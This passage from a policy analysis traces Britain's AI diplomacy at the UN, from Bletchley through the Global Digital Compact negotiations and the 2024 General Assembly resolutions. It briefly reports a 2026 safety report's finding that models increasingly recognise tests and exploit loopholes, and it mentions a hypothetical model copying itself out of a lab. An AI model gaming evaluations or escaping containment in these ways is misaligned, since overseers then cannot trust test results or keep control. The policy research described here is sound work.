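Sunak said afterwards that some people had opposed inviting China, that others had predicted no agreement with it, and that "both were wrong". He was right about the agreement, which China signed in November, but whether the invitation was wise depends on what China did later.

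### Guterres and the UN at Bletchley

The UK government's list of confirmed attendees included the UN and two of its agencies, the ITU and UNESCO. Guterres attended in person for the UN, but only on the second day. He landed in London from Kathmandu late on 1 November, after the governments had agreed the declaration and Teo's session on loss of control had finished.

On 26 October, the day Sunak spoke in London, Guterres launched the High-level Advisory Body on AI in New York. The launch came later than he had promised, but just in time for him to present the body at Bletchley. No public source shows that either side chose the date because of the other. *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists an academic from Moscow, whereas Russia was not represented at the summit.

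At the launch, Guterres declined to enter into "a host of doomsday scenarios" and spoke of disinformation, bias, surveillance and fraud (*Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*). A week later, he told the summit's participants that each careless release of a powerful model raised the risk "that people could lose control of it" (Guterres, 2023, *Secretary-General's Statement at the UK AI Safety Summit*). This was one item in a list that began with criminals and terrorists. The UN's own news service left the remark out of its report, *At UK's AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight* (UN News, 2023). The report's headline also attributes to him a claim he did not make, that the risks outweigh the rewards.

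Much of his speech concerned countries that were not at the summit. He cited a report in which no African country ranked among the top 50 for AI preparedness, and 21 of the 25 lowest scorers were African. He argued that AI needed new solutions but no new principles, because governments already had the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. There were over 100 sets of ethical principles for AI, and he feared "incoherence and gaps" without global oversight.

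Guterres and Sunak each described the other's project as a contribution to his own. Guterres wanted his advisory body "at the centre of a global network" and said Britain's proposed scientific report could help inform its work. The body's recommendations would then feed into the Global Digital Compact. Sunak welcomed the body when they met and looked forward to its advice, which would draw on the summit's discussions, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with Secretary-General of the United Nations António Guterres* (2023). That account begins with AI, but the United Nations' *Activities of Secretary-General in United Kingdom, 1-2 November* lists only the Middle East and the war in Ukraine as subjects of the same conversation.

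The declaration mentions the UN only in the phrase "United Nations Sustainable Development Goals". The governments promised four times to work through "existing international fora", but the only forum they named for frontier risk was future AI Safety Summits. Britain said more about the UN in the Chair's Summary, which diplomats could also quote but which did not carry other governments' consent. There it recorded that participants welcomed the advisory body's "diverse and expert membership" and that UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics had the broadest international reach of any such text.

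### From "State of the Science" to the International AI Safety Report

The summit's most lasting product is a scientific report. Sunak had proposed it in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), taking inspiration from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Guterres had suggested the IPCC to the Security Council in July as one of three models for a new UN body, but Sunak placed the report outside the UN.

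The two bodies also work differently. Two UN organisations founded the IPCC, every UN member can join, and governments approve its summaries line by line. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the AI report and provided his staff. The UK government's *"State of the Science" Report* (2023) says that he and other academics would summarise existing research on frontier AI without recommending policy, and that an advisory panel of government nominees would comment on drafts. About thirty governments had agreed to this, though Sunak told the summit that "the whole international community has agreed".

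The panel began work in February 2024. The UK government's announcement, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, lists Amandeep Gill, Guterres's envoy on technology, among the members. This gives the UN a seat, but Gill is a Secretariat official and cannot speak for the member states that have no seat. No panel member has a veto, because the writers have full discretion over the content. The panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* shows that China nominated Yi Zeng, who had warned the Security Council about extinction and had chaired a session at Bletchley.

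Bengio's team published an interim report in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*. The General Assembly did not appoint the members of the UN's own scientific panel on AI until February 2026, according to Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington. By then, the Bletchley process had produced two full reports.

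The second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), has a chapter on loss of control, which it classes as a malfunction, separate from malicious use. It found that safety tests had become less reliable because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. This is a serious problem for the remedy Dowden had offered the General Assembly.

The 2025 report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 report has a narrower scope and concentrates on risks at the frontier, partly to complement the UN's panel. As a result, detailed work on frontier risk, the subject Britain had raised at the UN, continues mainly outside the UN.

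In the declaration, governments had promised to "broaden" their cooperation to further countries, but the advisory panel did not grow. In July 2025 it had places for nominees of the UN, the EU, the OECD and the 30 countries that Britain had invited to Bletchley. The 2026 list has no new countries and no longer includes the United States.

### Thirty countries out of 193

Those 30 countries, including Britain, made up about 16 per cent of the UN's membership. They were unevenly spread across the regional groups that the UN uses for elections. The United States belongs to no group but votes with the Western one, so it is counted there.

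| UN regional group | UN members | Invited | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 14 | Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Netherlands, New Zealand, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, United States |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 9 | China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | 54 | 3 | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda |
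| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 3 | Brazil, Chile, Mexico |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | Ukraine |
| All | 193 | 30 | |

Britain invited nearly half of the Western group, compared with one in eighteen African states. The EU attended and indirectly represented the 21 member countries that Britain had not invited separately, which left 142 UN members unrepresented. The British government's list of attendees omitted the African Union but included one of its bodies, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, under "Academia and civil society".

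The summit looks far more representative by population than by number of states, because the 30 countries there included China, India, Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and the United States, and together contained well over half of the world's people. But India's large population does not make the summit more representative of Ghana's citizens, and the UN gives each state one vote in the General Assembly for that reason.

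At the summit, Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch minister for digitalisation, wanted more voices from the global South and was worried that generative AI would widen existing divides, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one*. In its final report in 2024, Guterres's advisory body examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of them, according to the United Nations version of the report. Slides from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, show that the Bletchley Declaration was one of the seven. The advisory body also found that only seven countries belonged to all of the initiatives, which was the maximum possible because the sample included a G7 statement.

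Britain defended the summit's size by arguing that a small meeting could get something done. The government promoted it as a "small, but focused group", and the speed of the process supports that defence, since the declaration came less than five months after the June announcement. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues more generally that consolidating AI governance would be "premature" and that many separate efforts can adapt faster to a fast-changing technology. The group was also not limited to allies, since China signed the declaration.

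The argument from speed has limits. The General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in March 2024, less than five months after Bletchley, so a universal body can act quickly when its members want to. Bletchley was also fast partly because governments had to commit to so little.

The missing countries mattered more for some dangers than others. A handful of countries were home to nearly all the companies training frontier models, so a meeting of those countries was a sensible place to start on the risk of a company losing control of its system. The absence of other countries mattered more for misuse, because a criminal can work from anywhere and, as participants noted, nobody can recall an open model after its release. Participants also expected the number of countries hosting frontier systems to rise rapidly. Ghana's ambassador had similarly told the Security Council in July that it would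 be hard to limit AI without global consensus.

Governments said more about the UN at the next summit, which Britain and South Korea co-hosted in Seoul in May 2024. In the Seoul Declaration, leaders welcomed the General Assembly's resolution and the talks on the Global Digital Compact, and looked forward to the advisory body's final report. However, only ten countries and the EU signed the declaration, as the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) shows. The UN was again a participant, but the ITU and UNESCO were not, according to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

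### The Security Council's members and the declaration

Of the fourteen governments that answered Cleverly in July, seven endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and seven were not at the summit.

| In the Security Council, July 2023 | Endorsed the declaration | Not at Bletchley |
|---|---|---|
| Treated loss of control or catastrophe as a real concern | China | Ecuador, Mozambique |
| Did not | Brazil, France, Japan, Switzerland, United Arab Emirates, United States | Albania, Gabon, Ghana, Malta, Russia |

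Britain's clearest gain was among the six governments in the lower middle cell. None of them had treated the danger as real in July, but less than four months later all six signed a declaration with wording on control, alignment and catastrophic harm. Even Brazil, which had objected to treating AI mainly as a security matter, could accept a text that also covered development and human rights. It is harder to tell whether any of the six had changed its mind. Some may have held the same view in July but used their few minutes to speak about other subjects, and others may have signed mainly for the passages on innovation or fairness.

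Britain had not invited any of the seven states in the right-hand column, so the column is not evidence of opposition, except perhaps in Russia's case. Five of them (Albania, Gabon, Ghana, Malta and Mozambique) were among the nine governments that had thanked Britain for the July meeting. Malta could at least cite the EU's endorsement.

Britain also did not invite Mozambique or Ecuador, two of the only three governments that had shared its concern about loss of control or catastrophe. This may be because neither had a frontier AI company, but Britain invited Kenya and Rwanda, which had none either.

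Including Britain, eight of the Security Council's fifteen members had now endorsed wording on the control of frontier AI. A resolution needs nine votes, and Russia could have vetoed one regardless. In the General Assembly, the 28 endorsers were far short of a majority. Mozambique, Ecuador and the other absent states could later negotiate with Britain over AI in the Global Digital Compact talks, which were open to all 193 UN members.

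## What Britain sought in the Global Digital Compact

British officials told the UN what they wanted from the Compact before ministers had begun to warn about frontier AI. The United Kingdom's *Contribution to the Global Digital Compact* (2023) is dated 28 April, two days before the UN's public consultation closed, according to Digital Watch's overview, *Global Digital Compact*. The paper is 15 pages long and deals at length with human rights, gender, internet governance, data and disinformation. AI is the tenth of eleven sections and takes up little more than a page.

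### The written contribution of April 2023

The officials opened the AI section by citing the benefits of faster medical research, savings in public services and better climate science, and called an environment that favours innovation "a societal imperative". They also wanted safeguards for human rights, security, sustainability and democratic values, which they argued would build public trust and so help AI to spread. Ministers had made the same argument in the white paper a month earlier.

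Britain wanted governments to use the Compact to promote AI's potential for sustainable development, reaffirm that states must protect human rights when they use AI, and support training for women and minorities. It suggested the OECD's AI principles or its own five as a reference point, and asked governments to share tools for measuring whether an AI system is trustworthy. It also wanted them to manage risk in the specific context where AI is used, with particular emphasis on bias and discrimination.

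The white paper proposed managing AI risk by context, with each regulator dealing with AI in its own field. This approach suits bias, because a biased system does harm when a bank or an employer uses it on people. It is poorly suited to loss of control, because if a model copied itself out of a laboratory during testing, before anyone had put it to use, it would be hard to say which regulator was responsible.

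The officials did not mention frontier AI, misalignment or loss of control. They came closest in the introduction, where they noted that new technologies can have "unintended and unexpected" effects on the economy, the environment, politics and human rights. They also asked for a secure-by-design approach to "promote safety and predictability". This echoes the March technology strategy, whose principles Cleverly later presented to the Security Council.

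The date explains most of this silence. The taskforce was four days old, and Sunak did not sign the joint statement on "existential threats" until almost four weeks later. But ministers had already given existential risk as an example in the white paper when describing their planned central function for monitoring risks, and officials left the example out when they described the same function to the UN.

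They were firmer about institutions. They asked governments not to use the Compact to create new structures or duplicate existing UN processes, arguing that new bodies would distract from putting commitments into practice and complicate "an already crowded landscape". In the section on data, they again asked governments not to seek new UN institutions. But they also proposed a pilot UN hub for sharing data with researchers. They apparently had no objection to a practical UN service and were more worried about bodies that would set norms or hold more meetings.

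Finally, the officials asked governments to leave lethal autonomous weapons, cyber security and cybercrime out of the Compact. A UN group of governmental experts was already discussing the weapons, and other UN processes dealt with cyber security and cybercrime.

This request looked awkward by July. Woodward named unregulated autonomous weapons as one of the dangers of AI, and Russia made the same argument about duplication, on the same two subjects, against the Council meeting. The cases differ, since Britain wanted to keep the subjects out of an agreement about development and digital cooperation, while Russia used them as a reason to keep AI out of the Council. But UNA-UK's reply to Russia, that the talks on autonomous weapons had reached a dead end, also applies to Britain's request.

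### From the AI session of May 2023 to the talks of 2024

On 25 May 2023, the day after Sunak met the company heads, governments and other participants spent an afternoon discussing AI to prepare for the Compact. One of the guiding questions in Digital Watch's *Thematic Deep-Dive* (2023) was how regulators and innovators could promote new technologies while protecting "human and planetary safety, human agency, and fundamental rights". This gave diplomats a clear opening to raise loss of control. A written British statement from the session is hard to find, so it is unclear whether Britain did so or repeated its April paper.

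Ministers met in New York on 21 September 2023 to prepare for the Summit of the Future. Dowden addressed the General Assembly the next day but did not mention the Compact, which governments would adopt at the summit.

Sweden and Zambia opened the consultations on the compact's text on 12 February 2024. The UN has video recordings of these informal meetings, but the most accessible written accounts come from Digital Watch, a website on digital policy. Digital Watch generated them automatically from the recordings and warns that they may contain errors. The entry for Britain, for example, gives the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) as "G-PAY". The accounts show what delegates probably said but are not reliable for exact wording.

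According to Digital Watch's *First round of informal consultations with member states, observers and stakeholders* (2024), the British delegate wanted AI systems to be secure, ethical and reliable. The delegate also asked for an inclusive and evidence-based understanding of AI's risks, drawing on the Bletchley summit, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. Britain wanted governments to agree more clearly on the Compact's content before choosing mechanisms to carry it out, and suggested that existing mechanisms could be a first step.

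If the account is accurate, Britain's position had changed in two ways since April 2023. It now raised the risks of AI in the talks and presented its own summit as a source of evidence. It also no longer ruled out new structures, but asked governments to wait. The summary does not mention loss of control, but that proves little because each national speaker had only three minutes and the British delegate also spoke about child safety, disinformation, data protection and internet governance.

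Sweden and Zambia circulated an outline of the Compact on 23 February with only a placeholder for the AI chapter. On 29 February the Swedish ambassador, Anna Karin Eneström, said they were holding the chapter back because of other ongoing UN discussions, according to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024). She probably meant the talks on the American resolution on AI, which the General Assembly adopted three weeks later. She asked governments for written proposals by 8 March. It is unclear whether Britain submitted a new paper or let the one from April 2023 stand.

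### How the AI clauses changed

The zero draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) appeared on 1 April with a full AI chapter. In May, Sweden and Zambia issued revision 1, which Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* reproduces. Revision 2 (United Nations, *Global Digital Compact*, 2024) is dated 26 June, and revision 3 (United Nations, *GDC Rev 3*, 2024) is dated 11 July. Governments adopted the final version (United Nations, *Annex I*) on 22 September.

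| Subject | Zero draft | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Harmonised safety standards; standards from national AI Safety Summits | Interoperable safety standards; good practices on AI safety | Interoperable safety standards | Only technical standards that "uphold safety" | As in revision 3 |
| Risk management | Harmonised | Interoperable | Interoperable | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
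| Human oversight of AI | Not mentioned | Not in the AI chapter | "Robust human oversight" | As in revision 2 | As in revision 2 |
| Scientific panel | Reports every six months; early warning | Reports at no set interval | Annual reports | Assessments of impact, risk and opportunity; no set interval | As in revision 3, with "Independent" in its name |
| Global dialogue | Annual, with experts from AI safety institutes | Annual contact group of officials responsible for AI safety and governance | Annual, for all member states | For governments and all stakeholders; no set interval | As in revision 3 |
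| UN's role in AI governance | "Central" | "Vital" | "Critical" | "Important" | "Important" |
| Money for poorer countries | Global fund with a $100 million target | Global fund with a $100 million target | Global fund, no amount | Options for financing | Options for voluntary financing that take account of the proposed fund |

The UN text closest to Britain's own approach was the zero draft of 1 April. In it, Sweden and Zambia proposed an annual dialogue that would include experts from government AI safety institutes and promote standards on non-military AI safety developed through "national AI Safety Summits and related international processes". Bletchley was then the only AI Safety Summit that had taken place, and Britain had set up its own institute there. Sweden and Zambia may have drawn on Bletchley simply because it was the obvious example, and there is no public evidence that British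 diplomats asked for the reference.

The zero draft proposed a scientific panel whose members would report every six months and "as necessary, provide early warning". Such a panel would also have suited a government worried about frontier AI. Companies were releasing new models several times a year, so a slower panel would often have described systems that people had already stopped using. But the panel was the kind of new UN structure that Britain had asked governments to avoid.

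In revision 1, the drafters removed both the reference to the summits and the early warnings. They did not publish their reasons, but one was probably that the dialogue would have spread standards from meetings to which most UN members were not invited.

AI safety remained prominent in revision 1. The drafters replaced the dialogue with an "International Contact Group on AI Governance", where officials responsible for AI safety and governance would meet once a year. They would build a shared understanding of safety frameworks and promote good practices on AI safety. Britain could have sent staff from its AI Safety Institute, but many countries would have had no comparable expert to send.

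About six weeks later, in revision 2, the drafters turned the group back into a dialogue, this time on AI governance in general and with every member state taking part in its own right. They dropped the specific task of sharing good practices on AI safety. In revision 3, they replaced governments' commitment to support interoperable safety standards and risk management with one to support compatible approaches to AI governance by sharing best practices. They kept a separate request for standards organisations to promote technical standards that uphold safety, and the general phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", which the American resolution had also used.

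The zero draft did not mention human oversight, but in revision 2 the drafters added a commitment by governments to "robust human oversight of AI systems", which remained in the final text. Oversight can mean that a civil servant checks a computer's decision on a benefit claim, or that engineers can stop a system that acts against their intentions. Only the second meaning concerns loss of control, and the Compact's wording covers both without distinguishing them. It is still the closest the Compact's AI chapter comes to the Bletchley wording on control.

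The drafters also kept a slightly reworded sentence from the zero draft about new "risks for humanity" that are not yet fully known. The sentence is in the preamble and applies to emerging technologies in general. Governments could accept it whether they were thinking of human extinction or harms to a great many people.

The final AI chapter does not contain the words "frontier", "alignment" or "catastrophic", and it does not mention loss of control. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries endorsed in November 2023, uses all three words, so those countries' diplomats had agreed wording to offer in New York. No draft of the chapter from April to September contains that wording, so either nobody proposed it or Sweden and Zambia judged that it would not win consensus.

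### The broken silence and the adoption

British diplomats left few written records of what they said while these drafts were circulating. In the Seoul Declaration, which the UK government published in May, Britain and the other signatories welcomed the talks on the Compact in general terms. The UK government's *UN Human Rights Council 56* (2024), which appeared on 2 July, between revisions 2 and 3, was more specific. In it, a British delegate told the Council in Geneva that governments should use the Compact to reinforce the principle that international law and human rights law apply online as they do offline, and to champion the ways digital technology can support human rights.

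Both requests date from April 2023, and the delegate did not mention frontier AI or safety. The speech is only weak evidence of what Britain was asking for in New York, because speakers at the Human Rights Council naturally talk about human rights. It does show that Britain was still raising its original priorities after Bletchley.

Two days later Labour won the general election. Starmer's government had been in office for less than a week when Sweden and Zambia completed revision 3 and put it under a "silence procedure". The draft would count as agreed unless a delegation objected by 3 p.m. New York time on 16 July. This procedure lets governments accept a compromise without publicly praising it, but a single objection can reopen the text.

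More than ten states objected, according to *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States*, published by the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation. Global Radar's blog post *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024) listed the European Union, the G77 group of developing countries, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia as objectors. It did not name Britain, but it said there were others, so the post doesn't establish whether the new government objected.

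The talks also became harder to follow from outside. Sweden and Zambia had published the earlier drafts but not revision 3. Campaigners complained about this three days after the deadline, in ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), and Global Radar reported that outsiders knew the text only through a leak. These sources therefore do not show who wanted the commitment on safety standards removed. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation listed cross-border data flows and the military use of technology as points on which governments clashed, but did not list AI safety.

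At the Summit of the Future on 22 September, Russia proposed a late amendment to the Pact for the Future, to which the Compact is an annex. The amendment, which did not concern frontier AI, would have stated that the UN must not intervene in matters within a country's domestic jurisdiction. The Republic of the Congo moved that the Assembly take no action on it, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, including China's. Governments then adopted the Pact and the Compact without a vote.

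### British requests and the final text

The table compares the main requests in Britain's April 2023 paper with what governments adopted 17 months later.

| British request | Adopted Compact | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Promote AI's potential for sustainable development | Recognises AI's "immense potential" for all the Sustainable Development Goals | Met |
| Reaffirm states' human rights obligations and companies' responsibilities | Commits governments to uphold human rights law throughout a technology's life cycle and calls on companies to respect rights | Met, though Britain wanted stronger language |
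| Emphasise bias and discrimination | Covers bias under data standards; no mention of it in the AI chapter | Partly met |
| Consider the OECD's and Britain's AI principles as a reference | Names UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics instead | Not met |
| Manage risk in proportion and by context | Supports a "risk-based approach"; does not mention context | Partly met |
| Promote secure-by-design technology | Promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI | Partly met |
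| Share best practices and assurance tools | Promotes sharing best practices; does not mention assurance tools | Partly met |
| Leave out autonomous weapons | Covers only the "non-military domain" | Met |
| Leave out cyber security | Avoids the word, but includes commitments on secure digital systems | Mostly met |
| Create no new UN structures | Creates a scientific panel and a global dialogue, and asks for a proposal for a UN digital office | Not met |

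Britain was most successful at getting topics left out of the compact. The military exclusion is wider than Britain's request, which concerned only lethal autonomous weapons. The result on cyber security was less clear. The zero draft and revision 2 included commitments on cybersecurity skills and standards. Governments dropped that label from the adopted text but kept part of the subject, in similar language about the "safe, secure and resilient functioning" of networks.

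UNESCO was a more natural choice than the OECD for a UN negotiation because most UN members do not belong to the OECD, whereas governments from every region had already approved UNESCO's recommendation. Britain had little reason to resist this choice, since the Bletchley Chair's Summary had recognised the recommendation's wide reach.

This comparison is seriously limited because the April 2023 paper, the fullest written British position on the Compact, predates everything that Cleverly and Dowden said at the UN. Britain did fairly well measured against that paper but poorly measured against Dowden's speech, because the Compact contains no common understanding of the extreme risks he described and no role for the independent testing he proposed. It would be wrong to call this a negotiating defeat without evidence that Britain had asked for either.

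### Who agreed with Britain

On 7 October 2024, governments explained their positions in the General Assembly. The UN General Assembly's *18th plenary meeting* (2024) is an official record, which makes it more reliable than the automatic summaries from earlier in the year. Britain's delegate, Young, welcomed the Compact's emphasis on sharing information and on "building independent scientific understanding of the opportunities and risks". He wanted UN bodies to "complement, iterate and amplify" the wider international work on AI. He regretted that the three summit texts lacked stronger language on human rights and gender, but did not complain that they contained too little about AI safety and did not mention loss of control.

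The United States had the position closest to Britain's on institutions and stated it more bluntly. Its delegate warned against duplication and said that nothing in the Compact required a new UN office on AI, which the United States did not support. According to Digital Watch, it had already opposed new institutions within the Compact in February. Switzerland pointed out that several UN forums dealt with AI and insisted that the panel and the dialogue build on them. The European Union was more comfortable with the two new bodies and wanted human rights to be part of their design, but it asked governments not to duplicate discussions in Geneva and at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting without decision-making powers.

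Australia, Canada and New Zealand negotiated together and, like Britain, emphasised human rights and a strong role for companies, engineers and campaigners. According to Digital Watch's automatic transcript, Canada's delegate called the UN's role "undeniably significant" on 29 February but wanted many other participants to share the work.

By contrast, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Assembly in October that the UN should have the leading role in governing AI and that governments should develop universally recognised rules through it. He said it did not serve humanity for "a small circle or small block" to monopolise the governance of new technologies. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration less than a year before, so it probably objected to small groups making rules for others rather than to every meeting outside the UN.

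The G77, which negotiates jointly with China, saw the Compact mainly as a matter of development. In February its spokesperson, from Uganda, criticised Sweden and Zambia's first issues paper for neglecting the transfer of technology to poorer countries, according to Digital Watch. In its statement on the zero draft, the G77 welcomed the measurable commitments but asked for more time before the first reading for delegations to consult their capitals. Two months earlier, Botswana had spoken for the African countries about money, technical help and the danger that AI would deepen inequalities.

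These priorities conflicted with Britain's over technology transfer. The final text referred to transfers on "mutually agreed terms", without the word "voluntary" that had appeared in the zero draft. Young and the American delegate told the Assembly in October that they understood such transfers to be voluntary. Pakistan, speaking for a group of 16 countries that included China, Cuba, Egypt and Russia, regretted the omission of agreed language on an open and non-discriminatory environment for science and technology.

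Cuba was the clearest example of a government that wanted a UN panel but did not share Britain's fears. Its ambassador called the AI provisions "completely new and essential" for the UN, urged the Assembly's president to get the panel established, and asked the Secretary-General to propose a global AI fund without delay. He worried that some countries might be left out of the technology, and did not mention the risk of losing control of AI systems. The fund had been the G77's most concrete prospect of money, but the drafters had steadily weakened it from a $100 million target to a request for financing options. The European Union now described it as "only one potential option".

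Non-Western countries also argued against duplication. Venezuela asked governments to avoid duplicating efforts or creating processes that not every member had agreed to. In February, the G77 had worried that new arrangements for reviewing the Compact might overlap with existing ones.

A few countries raised concerns closer to Britain's interest in frontier AI. According to Digital Watch's summary of the February talks, Costa Rica wanted governments to distinguish safe from unsafe AI and pointed out that no multilateral framework guided how companies and universities developed new technologies. Brazil, which had warned the Security Council against treating AI mainly as a security matter, supported an international scientific body or forum to build agreement about AI and study its social and economic effects. Neither country disagreed with Britain about the need for evidence, but both were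 more willing to create new international arrangements.

### Global danger without new UN bodies

Dowden had told the General Assembly that people might lose control of the most advanced AI and that governments had to act together. If the danger was global and potentially permanent, it seems odd that Britain had asked the UN, to which almost every government belongs, not to create anything new. Guterres drew the opposite conclusion from similar warnings and welcomed calls for a UN body on AI.

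Britain had reasonable concerns about new UN bodies. Each one needs staff, money, reports and meetings, and a small country may have only a few diplomats to follow them all. Two bodies with overlapping tasks can give conflicting advice or let governments choose whichever forum suits them. British officials' concern about implementation was also reasonable, because governments can spend years negotiating a committee's rules and feel that they have dealt with the problem.

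In the April 2023 paper, the officials also praised the Internet Governance Forum as a "discussion-only platform" where states, companies and civil society could talk on equal terms and nobody could impose a formal decision. They feared that governments would replace this arrangement for the internet with one that states controlled. For the same reason, they would probably have been wary of a UN body for AI in which governments that censor their citizens had a say over standards.

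The duplication argument, however, applies only where relevant work already exists. The UN had a group on autonomous weapons and several processes on cyber security, but no body responsible for assessing whether people might lose control of frontier AI. UNESCO worked on ethics, and the International Telecommunication Union promoted useful applications of AI and technical standards. The officials wrote their objection before Britain had expressed public concern about frontier risk, and it fits the subjects they had in mind much better than the one Dowden later raised.

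Britain was also adding to the number of AI initiatives. Within a year of the April paper, it had held the first AI Safety Summit, founded an AI Safety Institute and commissioned Bengio's scientific report. By the time of the zero draft, a UN scientific panel would have overlapped with Bengio's work. Britain could complain of duplication partly because it had moved faster than the UN. Guterres had suggested a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in July 2023, three months before Sunak announced his own version.

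Speed matters when a technology changes every few months, and an existing report is more useful than a better-constituted panel that has not been created. A division of labour in which a small group with technical knowledge studies frontier AI and the UN makes the results available to everyone else is therefore defensible. Young's remark about UN bodies that "amplify" wider international work fits this model. Under it, Britain could warn about frontier AI and be cautious about institutions without contradicting itself.

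But the model depends on a link between the two halves. Sweden and Zambia included one in the zero draft, which brought safety institutes into the UN dialogue and connected that dialogue to the work of the summits. This offered Britain a way to spread the results of Bletchley to all 193 members without a large new organisation. The wording disappeared within weeks, and the adopted AI chapter refers only to existing "initiatives and research networks" on which the panel should draw. Bengio's report fits that description, but so do many others. There is no sign in British diplomats' published statements that they fought for the stronger link. If they did not, they missed their best chance to reconcile the two aims.

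Britain eventually joined the consensus on the new panel and dialogue. The panel would assess evidence, and the dialogue would take place alongside existing UN meetings. Neither would be able to inspect a company or order anyone to stop training a model. These limits made both bodies easier for sceptics to accept, but left them far short of the "mechanisms of monitoring and governance" that Guterres had wanted.

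### How governments set up the panel and the dialogue

In the Compact, governments agreed only that the two bodies would exist. According to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, negotiations over the details began on 17 January 2025, and governments held five readings of a first draft between 1 April and 12 May. Several revisions followed. Under the fourth, which the United Nations (2025) issued on 17 July, the work of both bodies would be "limited to the non-military domain".

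The General Assembly adopted the terms of reference for the panel and dialogue on 26 August 2025 as resolution 79/325. The resolution provides for a 40-member panel, according to *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, from the civil society project CADE. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, nearly 17 months after adopting the Compact.

The Compact gives the panel the task of promoting scientific understanding through assessments of AI's impact, risks and opportunities. This is broad enough to include loss of control, although governments did not instruct the panel to study it. An armed force could lose control of an AI system just as a company could, but the panel's mandate excludes the military domain and would not cover that case.

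## How the British message changed during 2024

Besides the Global Digital Compact, governments at the UN General Assembly adopted three resolutions on AI in 2024, and Britain co-sponsored all three. None of the resolutions mentions loss of control or catastrophic harm, although Britain, the United States and China had accepted wording on control and catastrophic harm at Bletchley the year before. British speakers at the UN also said less about the dangers of AI in 2024 and more about its uses in development, human rights and peacekeeping.

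### Three resolutions in the General Assembly

| | American-led text | Chinese-led text | Text on military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 21 March 2024, without a vote | 1 July 2024, without a vote | 24 December 2024, by 159 votes to 2 with 5 abstentions |
| Subject | Civilian AI and sustainable development | Helping poorer countries to build and use civilian AI | AI in armed forces |
| British role | Original sponsor | Additional sponsor | Original sponsor |
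| British explanation | Joined an American statement and news conference | None in the UN's press coverage | None at the vote; a brief welcome in December |
| Closest wording to loss of control | Risk of "accidents"; human oversight of automated decisions | "Potential risks and challenges" | "Human judgment and control over the use of force" |

On 11 March, Britain was one of 55 countries that put forward the American-led draft of the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). In it, governments recognised that badly designed or malicious AI could deepen inequality, undermine reliable information and make accidents more likely. The text covers two of Dowden's three sources of risk, malicious use and accidents (which he had called misadventure), but leaves out the third, misalignment.

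The resolution also contains part of Dowden's remedy. Governments encouraged one another to promote testing AI systems for risks before release, and to let users and outsiders report flaws and incidents afterwards. They did not specify who should run the tests, so a company could still test its own systems. They also promoted human oversight, but their main example was reviewing automated decisions, not being able to stop a system.

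In the preamble, governments noted the work of the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and Guterres's advisory body. They did not mention Bletchley, perhaps because citing a meeting of some 30 countries would have made it harder to win over the rest.

Britain mostly let the American ambassador explain the UN resolution on AI. On 14 March Thomas-Greenfield (2024), in *Linda Thomas-Greenfield (USA) on the resolution on Artificial Intelligence*, read a statement on behalf of Britain and more than 50 other governments. The statement described AI's "enormous potential" in areas such as health, food and education, and the principles that AI systems should meet, but named no specific danger. Lederer (2024) reports in *The UN adopts a resolution backing efforts to ensure artificial intelligence is* that the British ambassador was one of six who joined her at a news conference after the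 vote a week later.

The Chinese-led text, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), is about training, infrastructure and money for developing countries. Its warning that improper or malicious AI "could pose potential risks and challenges" is even vaguer, and it lists none. Britain did not help to launch the draft, but the UN General Assembly library's record lists it among the additional sponsors, along with the United States and Russia. The Assembly adopted the text three days before the British general election, so sponsoring it was one of the Sunak government's last acts on AI at the UN. The UN's press account of the meeting, *Worried about Increasing Extreme Violence Worldwide*, summarises China's introduction but no British remarks.

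Fu Cong, the Chinese ambassador, told reporters that China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in governing AI, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. Governments accepted narrower wording, which supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in international development cooperation. Britain could endorse that without giving the UN any authority over AI companies. Fu also cited the resolution's call for a "non-discriminatory business environment" in his criticism of American plans to restrict investment in Chinese AI. But the American-led resolution contains almost the same phrase, so Britain was not taking China's side by sponsoring the Chinese resolution.

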